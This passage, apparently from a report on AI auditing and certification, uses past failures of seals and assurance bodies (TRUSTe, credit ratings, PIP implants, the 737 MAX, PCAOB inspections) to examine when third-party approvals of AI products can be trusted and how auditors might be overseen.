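| Change | Good models with a seal | Bad models with a seal | Share bad, with seal | Share bad, without seal |
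|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 30 | 14% | 9% |
| The audit catches 90% of bad applicants | 180 | 6 | 3% | 12% |
| Only 20% of bad models apply | 180 | 10 | 5% | 11% |
| 60% of good models apply | 540 | 30 | 5% | 16% |
| Every model has to apply | 900 | 50 | 5% | 100% |

If applications stay as they were, the audit has to catch two-thirds of the bad applicants to break even. Making audits compulsory helps even if the audit itself doesn't improve, and it also makes a missing seal informative, because every model without one has failed.

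Buyers rarely know which developers apply for audits, and developers' motives can lead them to seek an audit or avoid one. HireVue, which sells software that assesses job applicants, sought outside evaluations partly to rebuild trust after public criticism, according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). But some developers with a problem stay away. Cathy O'Neil, who founded the auditing firm ORCAA, told The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that she most often loses work because a company's lawyers fear she will find something they can't fix. A strict audit deters more of these companies than a lenient one, so better detection can also reduce the share of applicants with problems.

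### Online trust certificates

Third-party approval can mislead people in real markets. In the early 2000s, many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, which charged them up to $7,999 a year. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared certified and uncertified sites among roughly half a million of the most popular ones. The study measured trustworthiness with data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited each site, entered a different e-mail address in each sign-up form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed any downloads on a test computer to look for spyware.

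| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnline's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnline's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. They still did worse when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. This second comparison addressed the possibility that certified sites tend to be complicated and so can fail an automated test in more ways.

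TRUSTe relied largely on applicants' descriptions of themselves and had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. BBBOnline, run by the Better Business Bureau, examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local branch. Its sites look better than average, but with only three failures among 287 sites, the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 0.2% to 3.0%, so the advantage could be due to chance.

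TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards rating sites as untrustworthy. It added that two of the four sites Edelman had singled out were no longer members. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. These are fair points, but a harsh test would lower the scores of uncertified sites too. The objection about privacy is stronger, because a site could flood people with e-mail and still follow TRUSTe's rules. Even if that explained the whole gap between certified and uncertified sites, visitors who took the seal as a sign of general good conduct would have been misled.

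Edelman suggests that a seal like this can survive because people are slow to update a good first impression. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. The early members had earned the seal a good reputation, and later members benefited from it. Meanwhile, BBBOnline had a backlog of applicants, issued only 631 privacy certificates and eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

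### Two audits of hiring software

Readers can easily mistake an accurate finding about one use of a product for approval of the whole product. In 2020 HireVue hired ORCAA to examine its pre-built assessments for early-career candidates. The assessments scored candidates' recorded interviews and games, and the employer then rejected the lowest-ranked candidates. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) states that this was "not a comprehensive audit" and that the use it examined was not necessarily representative of HireVue's business.

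When HireVue announced the audit's results in January 2021, it quoted ORCAA's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". In ORCAA's report, "the assessments" refers to the pre-built ones. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* reports that Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution accused HireVue of mischaracterising the audit, which HireVue's chief executive denied. HireVue told The Markup that its press release had specified the scenario, and that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use. But HireVue also called that use "representative", which is hard to reconcile with ORCAA's description.

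ORCAA's audit of HireVue consisted mainly of interviews and document review. ORCAA did not analyze the software's code or training data, although HireVue said it had not limited ORCAA's access. ORCAA accepted HireVue's word that it had made the promised fixes, and relied on its assurances about data security, which were based on certificates from other bodies. A buyer who trusted what ORCAA's report said about security was therefore relying on certificates that ORCAA had not checked.

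The auditors of pymetrics, a software company that assesses candidates through simple games, instead examined the code. They found it largely free of social bias, according to *Who audits the auditors*, but did not address whether the software picked the best applicants. In 2022, pymetrics' chief executive told HR Brew that a study of that question was still awaiting publication. Both companies could truthfully advertise an independent audit, though one audit had looked at code and the other mostly at people's concerns.

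Advertising that an audit took place also draws attention away from what it found. ORCAA found that HireVue set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score because they contained too little speech, at rates that differed between ethnic groups. The main cause was very short answers such as "I don't know", which HireVue then began to score by algorithm. An employer could learn more from these details than from the sentence in the press release, but at first had to sign a legal agreement to read the eight-page report.

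HireVue later linked to the report from a statement of its ethical credentials, which also mentioned an expert advisory board and a set of AI principles. Such a link is harmless if people follow it, but a developer can list an unfavourable audit as easily as a favourable one, so the listing alone is no evidence of quality.

### When the buyer or regulator stops checking

A seal can do harm by replacing a better check. In the example of 1,000 models, suppose a buyer's own test catches half of the bad models and passes all the good ones. If the buyer tests only models without a seal, 14% of the sealed models it buys untested are bad, compared with 4.6% of the unsealed models that pass its test.

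Regulators can make the same mistake, as they did when they wrote credit ratings into their rules. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy, and named TRUSTe's and BBBOnline's as examples. Edelman later found that TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

Some evidence suggests that certificates also make individual users less careful. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a consultancy's summary of an online study, describes how 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before they tried it, people who had been told it was certified rated their trust at 3.53, compared with 3.19 for those who had not, and their vigilance at 3.67, compared with 3.87. Both effects faded with use, as people saw how reliable the system was. People also followed correct advice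 from an unreliable system more often when it was certified. The small loss of vigilance is more worrying for a hospital or employer that cannot quickly see when a model is wrong.

### Whether people can tell strong labels from weak ones

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether labels raise trust. Scharowski (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302, and found that labels could reassure them about privacy but not about how well a system performed.

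De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, found that a label clearly affected how people judged fictional AI systems in three experiments. In the largest, with 846 people, those who saw a label rated the system's competence at 5.06 out of 7, compared with 4.27 without one. Their intention to use it was 4.04, compared with 3.40. The effect was about the same for a system that screened job applications as for one that recommended music, although a bad decision about a job does far more harm.

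Seeing a labelled system also lowered trust in the next system from 4.21 to 3.92 if that one had no label. This reaction is sensible if good models are more likely to have the label, but wrong in a market like TRUSTe's.

In another of these experiments, people trusted a label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI more than a plain one. The list showed what the certifier cared about but not how thoroughly it had checked, so a weak certifier could gain the same trust by printing a longer label.

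*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered experiment, found that seals generally did not change trust in AI systems, except among people who trusted the issuing institution. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but they also understood those seals least.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, tested whether stronger assurance makes people trust an automated adviser more. They asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance with either a certified human adviser or an automated one. The automated adviser had no label, certification by a reliable agency, or a mathematical proof that it would respect their preferences. Such a proof covers every possible input, which no set of tests can do. The level of assurance made almost no difference to trust. The median investment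 was somewhat higher with the adviser that had the proof, at €65,000 compared with €50,000, but the difference was not reliable.

Learning whether one investment had succeeded changed people's trust more than a proof did, even though a single result is weak evidence because a good adviser can be unlucky.

People use labels better when the labels show a level. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2025) showed 102 people labels that rated a product's data security and privacy as low, intermediate or high, and they trusted products with higher ratings more. They treated unlabelled products like those with an intermediate rating. But the ratings described the product, not how thoroughly it had been checked, and a product can be rated highly after very little checking. Nobody in these experiments had to judge from a report how thorough an audit had been.

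Some people also claim to recognise seals that do not exist. In a British survey reported in Amtivo's *Britain's trust problem*, 33% of respondents who were very confident they could spot a fake trust mark claimed to know a mark Amtivo had made up, compared with 10% of those who were not at all confident. Amtivo sells certification, so it has an interest in the public learning to recognise real marks, but the result should still worry a buyer who relies on a familiar-looking logo.

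### The case for approvals

Without approvals, people often have no useful information about an AI system's quality. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) studied this situation with a small artificial market in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*. Participants did three kinds of task, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and in each of ten rounds could hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. Without information about the systems' quality, participants used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad ones were common, and they learned little from experience.

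In the experiment, showing each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, improved decisions enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. It helped less when bad systems dominated the market. The accuracy scores were always true, so the result supports honest disclosure but is not evidence for a seal that half the bad applicants can get.

Separate testing by each user is also expensive and imprecise. If 50 hospitals each see 40 sepsis cases during a test, and the model catches 80% of cases, each hospital can measure that rate only to within about 12 percentage points. A shared audit of all 2,000 cases can measure it to within about 2 points. Separate tests at $60,000 each would also cost the hospitals $3 million in total, and few hospitals would get to see the developer's records. Patients and job applicants could not test anything. Each hospital could better use its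 40 cases to check for a large local failure, such as the model catching only half the cases on its wards.

According to research reviewed by Erlei and colleagues, displaying restaurant hygiene grades prominently improved hygiene and drew customers to cleaner restaurants. Public inspectors usually award these grades, so a dirty restaurant can't avoid one by not applying. But Erlei and colleagues also note that public report cards in health care led some providers to choose which patients they treated, which can improve a score without improving care.

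*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that certification can give buyers a usable signal until legislation catches up. Under its proposal, the law sets a minimum, technical standards define that minimum precisely, and certifiers check for compliance with the standards. It concedes that certification may change little if buyers don't care about it. A more basic problem is that certifiers can start before the standards exist. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warns that vague criteria have left certificates for companies' environmental and social conduct at risk of becoming "cheap talk". An AI certificate issued before standards exist is therefore useful only if the certifier publishes its own precise criteria.

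### Questions to ask of any approval

- **Is this the product and use that I am buying?** If the auditor examined a different version, group of people or setting, the result may not apply.
- **What would have made it fail?** An approval that no result could have prevented carries no information.
- **How many applicants has the certifier rejected, and how many approvals has it withdrawn?** A very low number may mean that bad developers stay away, but TRUSTe's two revocations in ten years had a worse explanation.
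- **Who has to apply?** If the audit is voluntary, ask why this developer wanted it and what its competitors did.
- **What did the auditor check, and what did it take on the developer's word?** This includes certificates from other bodies.
- **Can I read the full findings?** If only a press release is available, treat it as advertising.
- **Do the certifier's terms let me rely on the approval?** A certifier that disclaims all responsibility loses little by being wrong.
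- **Which of my own checks would I drop because of it?** Keep any check that covers something the auditor did not test.

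## How assurance has failed and what prevents it

Credit-rating agencies, a German testing company, the US aviation regulator and a New York State commission all approved products that later proved faulty. All were established bodies with legal standing, and most of the people involved probably believed their approvals were sound. But each body relied heavily on what the makers said about their products and did too little to check the products themselves.

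### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold bonds that paid out from the borrowers' repayments. They divided each pool into layers, and the lowest layer took the first losses. The rating agencies gave most of a typical pool their top rating, triple-A. Moody's alone gave that rating to $869 billion of mortgage securities in 2006, according to the chairman of the official inquiry into the crisis, quoted in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*.

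The rating agencies worked from data that the banks supplied, such as each borrower's credit score and the size of the loan. They generally did not check these figures against the loan files. Until late 2006, Moody's had no model designed for subprime loans, which go to people with poor credit. By then it had rated nearly 19,000 subprime securities.

The banks that issued the securities also paid for the ratings. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee reported that annual revenue at the three largest agencies rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex products. Its investigators concluded that the agencies had let Wall Street influence their analysis for the money.

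Older evidence also suggests that who pays affects the rating. Moody's began charging issuers for bond ratings in 1970, while S&P charged investors until 1974 and then switched to charging issuers too. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P switched and no different afterwards. They rose only for bonds where S&P had more to gain from leniency, because it expected higher fees or the issuer was weaker.

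An issuer that pays a rating agency may also show it more private information, so a higher rating is not necessarily a less accurate one. Agencies paid by issuers improved at predicting defaults relative to agencies paid by investors, which is a serious objection to treating the 1974 change as pure bias. But this evidence comes from ordinary company bonds, which agencies had rated for decades. Mortgage securities had a short record, and a few large banks brought the agencies much of that business.

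Charging investors instead would not remove the conflict, because an investor who already owns a bond benefits from a high rating. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings favoured the paying client. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who would presumably notice a poor-quality rating.

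The agencies badly underestimated how many borrowers would default together if house prices fell nationwide. When that happened, they had to downgrade 83% of the securities that Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006. According to Insurance Journal (2011), Senate investigators treated the mass downgrades as the immediate trigger of the crisis and published internal documents in which agency staff had warned about the mortgage market.

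Nicolas Weill, who had led Moody's monitoring of these securities, defended the company before the inquiry, testifying that in early 2007 it believed the securities had enough protection against losses (Weill, 2010, *Testimony of Nicolas Weill*). Moody's may well have believed this, but Moore and colleagues' experiments suggest that a paid auditor can sincerely believe a biased figure. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also blamed the buyers, who had "blindly relied on credit rating agencies as their arbiters of risk".

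The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required credit rating agencies to have internal controls over their methods and required federal regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. S&P paid about $1.4 billion in 2015 to settle government lawsuits over its ratings, and Moody's paid about $860 million in 2017. Issuers still choose and pay their rating agencies. Congress had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study a system in which someone other than the issuer assigned the agency, but the SEC never adopted one.

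### The coding error at Moody's

Moody's also discovered a fault in one of its own models and kept quiet about it. In 2006 it built a model to rate a new kind of note whose value depended on the creditworthiness of large companies. In January 2007 an analyst tried to work out why an investment bank's model gave different results, and found a coding error in Moody's own model. The SEC (2010) later established that the error had raised the model's output by 1.5 to 3.5 notches, or steps on the rating scale, for notes from eleven issuers, worth just under $1 billion.

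Moody's corrected the code in February. In April its European rating committee voted to keep the ratings unchanged, partly because a downgrade could harm Moody's reputation. One member had written in an e-mail that they would rather accept favourable assumptions than allow "the possibility of a hint that the model has a bug".

The committee began downgrading the notes in January 2008 and attributed the change to market conditions. The public learned of the error that May, when the *Financial Times* obtained internal documents. Moody's then investigated and dismissed three managers. The SEC did not bring a fraud case, because the committee had met in Europe and it was unclear whether US law applied. Dodd-Frank later settled that question for similar cases.

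The analyst found the error by comparing two models that different people had built for the same job. An auditor can do the same with a grading program, but the comparison helps the public only if someone has a duty to report the result. The audit contract should therefore require the auditor to tell everyone who received an affected opinion as soon as it finds an error in its own method.

### PIP breast implants

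The French company PIP sold silicone breast implants across Europe with a CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU safety rules. For risky medical devices, a private body has to check compliance first. PIP chose and paid the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, which certified PIP's quality system from 1997 and later examined its design documents.

TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. According to the court record, it never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. It therefore saw the company's procedures and the description of an approved medical gel, but not what was inside the implants.

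PIP filled many of its breast implants with a cheaper silicone that no regulator had approved for medical use. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted to police that staff hid the evidence before TÜV's inspectors arrived. As with Volkswagen's cars, the examiner saw good behaviour only because the company knew when it was being examined.

One patient who sued TÜV argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. A factory that makes 30,000 implants a year, with 300 grams of gel in each, needs nine tonnes of gel. If its invoices show only two tonnes, an auditor should ask where the rest came from. An auditor can check a developer's training records against its computing bills in the same way.

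In 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration inspected the same factory, because PIP sold saltwater implants in the United States, and warned Mas by letter of serious manufacturing faults. The fraud came to light only in March 2010, when French inspectors visited the factory after surgeons had reported unusually many ruptures. They found the unapproved silicone and stopped sales. By then, several hundred thousand women around the world had PIP implants.

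TÜV argued that PIP had deceived it, and that the rules required it to check the quality system and the documents, not the implants. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice largely accepted this reading of the rules. It ruled that a body like TÜV had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV had done enough, until an appeal court in Paris found it negligent in 2021. A French court had convicted Mas of fraud in 2013.

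EU rules now require an unannounced visit at least once every five years, with tests on samples of the product. Even at that frequency, this is an improvement, because a company that can't predict the visit has to keep its factory ready for inspection every day. But a manufacturer still chooses and pays the body that certifies it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified that the Boeing 737 MAX met its safety rules. The plane's new software, MCAS, could push the nose down without a command from the pilots if a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply.

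US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. At first it delegated 28 of 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface each time it activated, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

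The Boeing employees who did the delegated work had a formal duty to the FAA, but Boeing decided their pay and promotion. In a 2016 company survey, which a House of Representatives committee later published, 39% of respondents reported perceiving undue pressure.

The reviewers who approved MCAS missed that one faulty sensor could make it push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds, but its pilot manual did not describe MCAS. A Lion Air plane crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines plane in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

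Data from the first plane's flight recorder pointed to MCAS. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency told airlines to remind pilots what to do. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded them only after the second crash.

The FAA maintained that it had followed its normal process. A committee of experts appointed by the Transportation Department agreed in January 2020, and also defended delegation, because the FAA would struggle to employ enough specialists to do all the work itself. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. But if the FAA did follow its normal process, that process was inadequate, because it didn't guarantee that the agency would reassess a minor system when it became a powerful one.

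A law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, gives the FAA a say over which employees do the delegated work, and makes it illegal to put undue pressure on them. The FAA still delegates work to manufacturers. It took back the job of issuing safety certificates for individual 737 MAX planes in 2019 and returned part of it to Boeing in September 2025.

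### New York City's DNA software

New York City's medical examiner wrote a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) for DNA samples that mix material from several people. It calculated how much more likely the sample was if it included the suspect's DNA than if it came only from strangers. A state commission approved FST in December 2010, and the laboratory then used it in about 1,350 cases.

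The commission and its scientific advisers reviewed the laboratory's tests of FST on samples with known contributors, but did not examine the source code. Nobody paid the commission for an approval, since both it and the laboratory were public bodies. But the laboratory had built FST, tested it and then presented FST's results in court, so it had a strong interest in the program's reputation.

The approval did not cover a change that the laboratory made in 2011, after the main tests. Under certain conditions, the new version left some of the DNA data out of its calculation. The laboratory did not mention this in its published descriptions of the method.

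For years the laboratory had refused defence lawyers' requests for the code. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered it to give the code to lawyers for a defendant named Kevin Johnson. Their expert, Nathaniel Adams, found the undisclosed step and concluded that nobody should take the program's correctness for granted. A court order kept the details secret until October 2017, when Caproni lifted it at the request of the news organisation ProPublica.

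The laboratory replied that the change was small and that its results were still valid. It may have been right in most cases. Reading the code showed what the program did, but not how often the extra step changed an answer enough to matter. To learn that, someone would have had to rerun old cases with and without the step.

The laboratory replaced FST with other software in 2017. In 2020 New York's highest court ruled that a trial judge should not have admitted FST results without first holding a hearing on whether scientists generally accepted the tool, and that approval by the state's advisers was not a substitute for the hearing. The simplest lesson for an auditor is to compare the date of the validation study with the date of the last change to the code.

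### The allegations against Delve

Software companies show their customers SOC 2 reports and certificates for ISO 27001, an information security standard. Delve is a start-up that sells software for gathering the evidence auditors need for both. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, deepdelver (2026), alleged in *Delve* that the start-up fabricated evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions for them, and that certification firms then signed those conclusions.

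These are allegations, not the findings of a court or regulator. Delve's chief executive called the allegations "falsified", according to Infinity Compliance. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that the company attributed similarities between its customers' reports to standard industry templates, and that some customers announced they were moving to competitors. Their departure is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because a customer might leave just to protect its own reputation.

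IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies relying on a flawed certificate may bear the legal consequences themselves. A buyer can reduce this risk by asking the audit firm directly who collected the evidence and who drafted the conclusions. Two reports from the same firm may reasonably describe the standard in the same words, but identical test results for two very different companies would need an explanation.

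### Early signs and safeguards

A relying party could have seen some of the warning signs in these cases before anyone was hurt. Others were visible only from inside the auditors' organizations, which is one reason to inspect auditors as well as products.

| What failed | Where it happened | Early sign | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The certifier judged documents and never examined the product | PIP, FST | The report lists no samples, records or code that the certifier examined itself | Tests on randomly chosen samples, and checks against purchase records |
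| The maker knew when the examiner was coming | PIP | Every visit is by appointment | Unannounced visits, and samples bought as an ordinary customer |
| The maker's staff did most of the checking | 737 MAX | The delegated share keeps growing, or staff report pressure | Outside examiners keep whatever is new or most dangerous |
| The product changed after its approval or early review | 737 MAX, FST | The version in use is newer than the one in the report | An expiry condition, and a fresh test after any important change |
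| The subject chose and paid the certifier | Credit ratings, PIP | Subjects move to whichever certifier is most lenient | Assignment by someone else, with a second measurement |
| One method supported a huge number of approvals | Credit ratings | Almost everything gets the top grade | A second model by other people, and regular comparison with outcomes |
| The certifier hid its own mistake | Moody's coding error | The certifier has never published a correction | A duty to tell relying parties, and a separate team to investigate |

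An early sign is a reason to ask for more evidence, but it does not prove a failure. Many honest certifiers visit by appointment because they need particular staff to be present, and a good product can deserve the top grade.

### Inspecting the auditors

Inspection is the best-supported method of overseeing auditors. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects large audit firms every year and small ones at least every three years. Its inspectors, unlike the engineers who did the backchecks in Gujarat, mostly read the auditor's working papers and check whether the evidence supported the opinion.

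The most serious finding is a Part I.A deficiency, meaning that the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence. The company's accounts may still have been correct. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
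| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These "Big Four" together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

These rates don't describe all of a firm's audits, because inspectors choose most of the audits they review for their risk. Smaller firms do worse on average. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) gives a rate of 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024 across all the firms inspected. Inspectors found fault with 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). AI auditing will probably have many small, new firms too, so AI developers shouldn't assume that an inspectorate would find mostly good work.

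Deficient audits among the Big Four fell from 50 out of 255 in 2024 to 20 out of 256 in 2025, a drop too large to be chance. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents the industry, reports that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six firms was linked to a restatement, in which a company corrects its published accounts. This is mildly reassuring, but errors can take years to be discovered.

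The inspectors may also have become more lenient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) makes this argument but describes it as speculative. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced all but one of its board members. A year earlier the PCAOB had published a study explaining a smaller improvement, but this time it published none. It finished two of the four reports in May, one in June and one in late July, which could mean that some firms had persuaded the board to drop findings from the drafts.

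Enforcement also dropped after the PCAOB changed its chair in July 2025. According to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026), the PCAOB completed 28 disciplinary cases about audits in roughly the first seven months of the year (about four a month) and five in the rest (about one a month). The decline fits a change in policy, but we can't tell from it whether inspectors overlooked faults in the Big Four's audits.

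Outsiders can't tell better audits from weaker inspections because the PCAOB both conducts the inspections and produces the score. The PCAOB already chooses some audits at random and could publish those results separately. With 20 random audits at each of the Big Four, it could measure a deficiency rate of 20% across the four firms to within about 9 percentage points. Using only random audits would remove the effect of changes in how the PCAOB picks risky audits, but not the effect of changes in how strictly it inspects them. To detect changes in strictness, a second team could reinspect some of the same audits without seeing the first team's findings.

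Better evidence that inspection improves audits comes from foreign companies listed in the United States. Some governments did not let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, so *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) could compare auditors who were open to inspection with those who were not. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in its controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The two groups had looked alike before the inspections began, and the difference appeared in countries with and without a local audit regulator.

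The study was not an experiment, and countries that kept inspectors out may have changed in other ways at the same time. More warnings could also reflect caution rather than accuracy. But caution alone does not easily explain all three results, so the study is fairly good evidence that auditors work better when somebody may check their files.

Even a long-established inspectorate doesn't guarantee steady improvement. In a survey of audit regulators in 52 jurisdictions, the average rate of inspection findings over three years rose from 30% to 33%, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. Regulators may have become stricter or audits may have become worse, but the average doesn't show which.

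An inspector of AI auditors could review their files and also give them proficiency tests, in which they examine models with planted flaws. The inspector would know the right answers, so a change in the pass rate would be easier to interpret than a change in the PCAOB's figures, as long as the tests stayed equally hard.

### Accreditation and ISO/IEC 42006

Accreditation is a formal check that an auditor is competent to do a particular kind of work. In July 2025 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems. The requirements include what auditors need to know about AI and how much time they should spend. A national accreditation body can use the standard to decide which organisations to approve.

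The certificates are based on a different standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how a company manages AI. A company could have clear responsibilities, good records and a sound process for assessing risk and still sell a sepsis model that misses a third of cases. A hospital should therefore treat accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 as evidence that a certifier can review management, not that it can test models.

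It is too early to know whether the new standard will make AI certificates more reliable. Older cases suggest official recognition isn't enough. German authorities had designated TÜV Rheinland to certify medical devices, and US regulators had recognised the large rating agencies long before the crisis. An accreditation body that reviews only an auditor's procedures could repeat TÜV's mistake in its own assessment of auditors. It would do better to watch the auditor at work or test whether the auditor can find a known flaw in a model.

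### Legal liability

The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a false pass if discovery is unlikely. In the earlier example of a laboratory with a 5% chance of discovery, adding $2 million in court damages would raise the expected cost of a false pass from $100,000 to $200,000, still only half the fees the laboratory would risk by reporting honestly.

Liability can also make certifiers more cautious without making them more accurate. Dodd-Frank made it easier to sue rating agencies. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found that the agencies then gave companies lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and that their downgrades became less informative to investors. They found no evidence that ratings became more accurate. Ratings could have changed for other reasons after the crisis, but the pattern is consistent with agencies protecting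 themselves.

A sudden increase in liability may drive certifiers away. Dodd-Frank made credit rating agencies liable as experts for ratings that appeared in certain official sales documents. In July 2010 the agencies refused to let issuers include the ratings in those documents. Sales of some bonds stalled, because SEC rules required the ratings to be there. The SEC quickly let issuers leave them out, so the new liability had little practical effect.

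PIP's patients sued the certifier, TÜV, for a different reason, because PIP had gone bankrupt and TÜV could still pay. Liability can compensate people in that position even if it does not prevent the harm, though their cases against TÜV took more than a decade. A claim is easier to prove if the rules state exactly what the certifier had to check, whereas TÜV could argue that nobody had required it to test an implant.

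Brundage and colleagues propose targeted safe harbours, which would protect auditors and researchers from some legal claims if they followed established good practice. This would help small auditors that a large developer could ruin with a lawsuit. But good practice in AI auditing is still unsettled, so a safe harbour written now might protect an auditor who followed a weak checklist. A narrower version could protect auditors from developers' claims over honest findings, while leaving them liable to the public for careless ones.

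### Auditing again after an incident

The 737 MAX provides some evidence that a thorough new review after an accident finds faults beyond the one that caused it. Regulators grounded the plane for 20 months in the United States and longer in some other countries. During that time, tests revealed a separate problem in how the flight computers handled errors, and Boeing found wiring that could short-circuit. Boeing had to correct both as well as MCAS.

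But a review covers only what the reviewers choose to examine. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because the bolts meant to hold it were missing. That was a manufacturing fault, and the earlier review had concentrated on the design. After an incident with a model, an auditor should examine the process that let the fault through as well as test whether the developer has fixed it.

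A fault in the auditor's own method should also trigger new audits. If the program that grades a chatbot's answers has a bug, for example, the auditor should review every opinion that relied on it. The auditor can start by rerunning a random sample of old cases, then extend the work if any conclusion changes. This is much easier if the auditor has kept the data, the code and a list of everyone who received each opinion.

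No general rule requires a new independent audit after a serious incident with an AI model, so the developer can usually decide whether to allow one. An auditor can at least write this requirement into the contract and define "serious incident" in a way that does not depend on the developer's assessment.

### A proposed body to oversee AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want the government to have the final say over the standards of their proposed "auditor of auditors". They also propose tiered certificates with endorsements for specialities, so that an expert in hiring tools could not claim expertise in cyberattacks. Companies, charities, investors and insurers would pay for published studies of the quality of AI audits.

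There is no direct evidence for a body of this kind in AI, so the case for it depends on how similar AI audits are to financial ones. They differ in at least one important way. Accountants keep their own working papers, which the PCAOB can read. An embedded evaluator may do much of its work on the developer's laptops and leave the evidence there, so an inspector would need the developer's permission to check the audit. A law creating an inspectorate would have to give it direct access to that material. Until then, an evaluator could ask the developer to keep a sealed copy of everything the evaluation relied on.

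The PCAOB is also vulnerable to political control. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, and it survived only because the Senate removed that provision. Companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through fees, but the SEC approves its budget and appoints its board. A body for AI auditors would be harder to weaken if its members had long, staggered terms and a law set its levy for several years at a time. It should also have to publish its inspection results in enough detail for outsiders to notice if it became more lenient.
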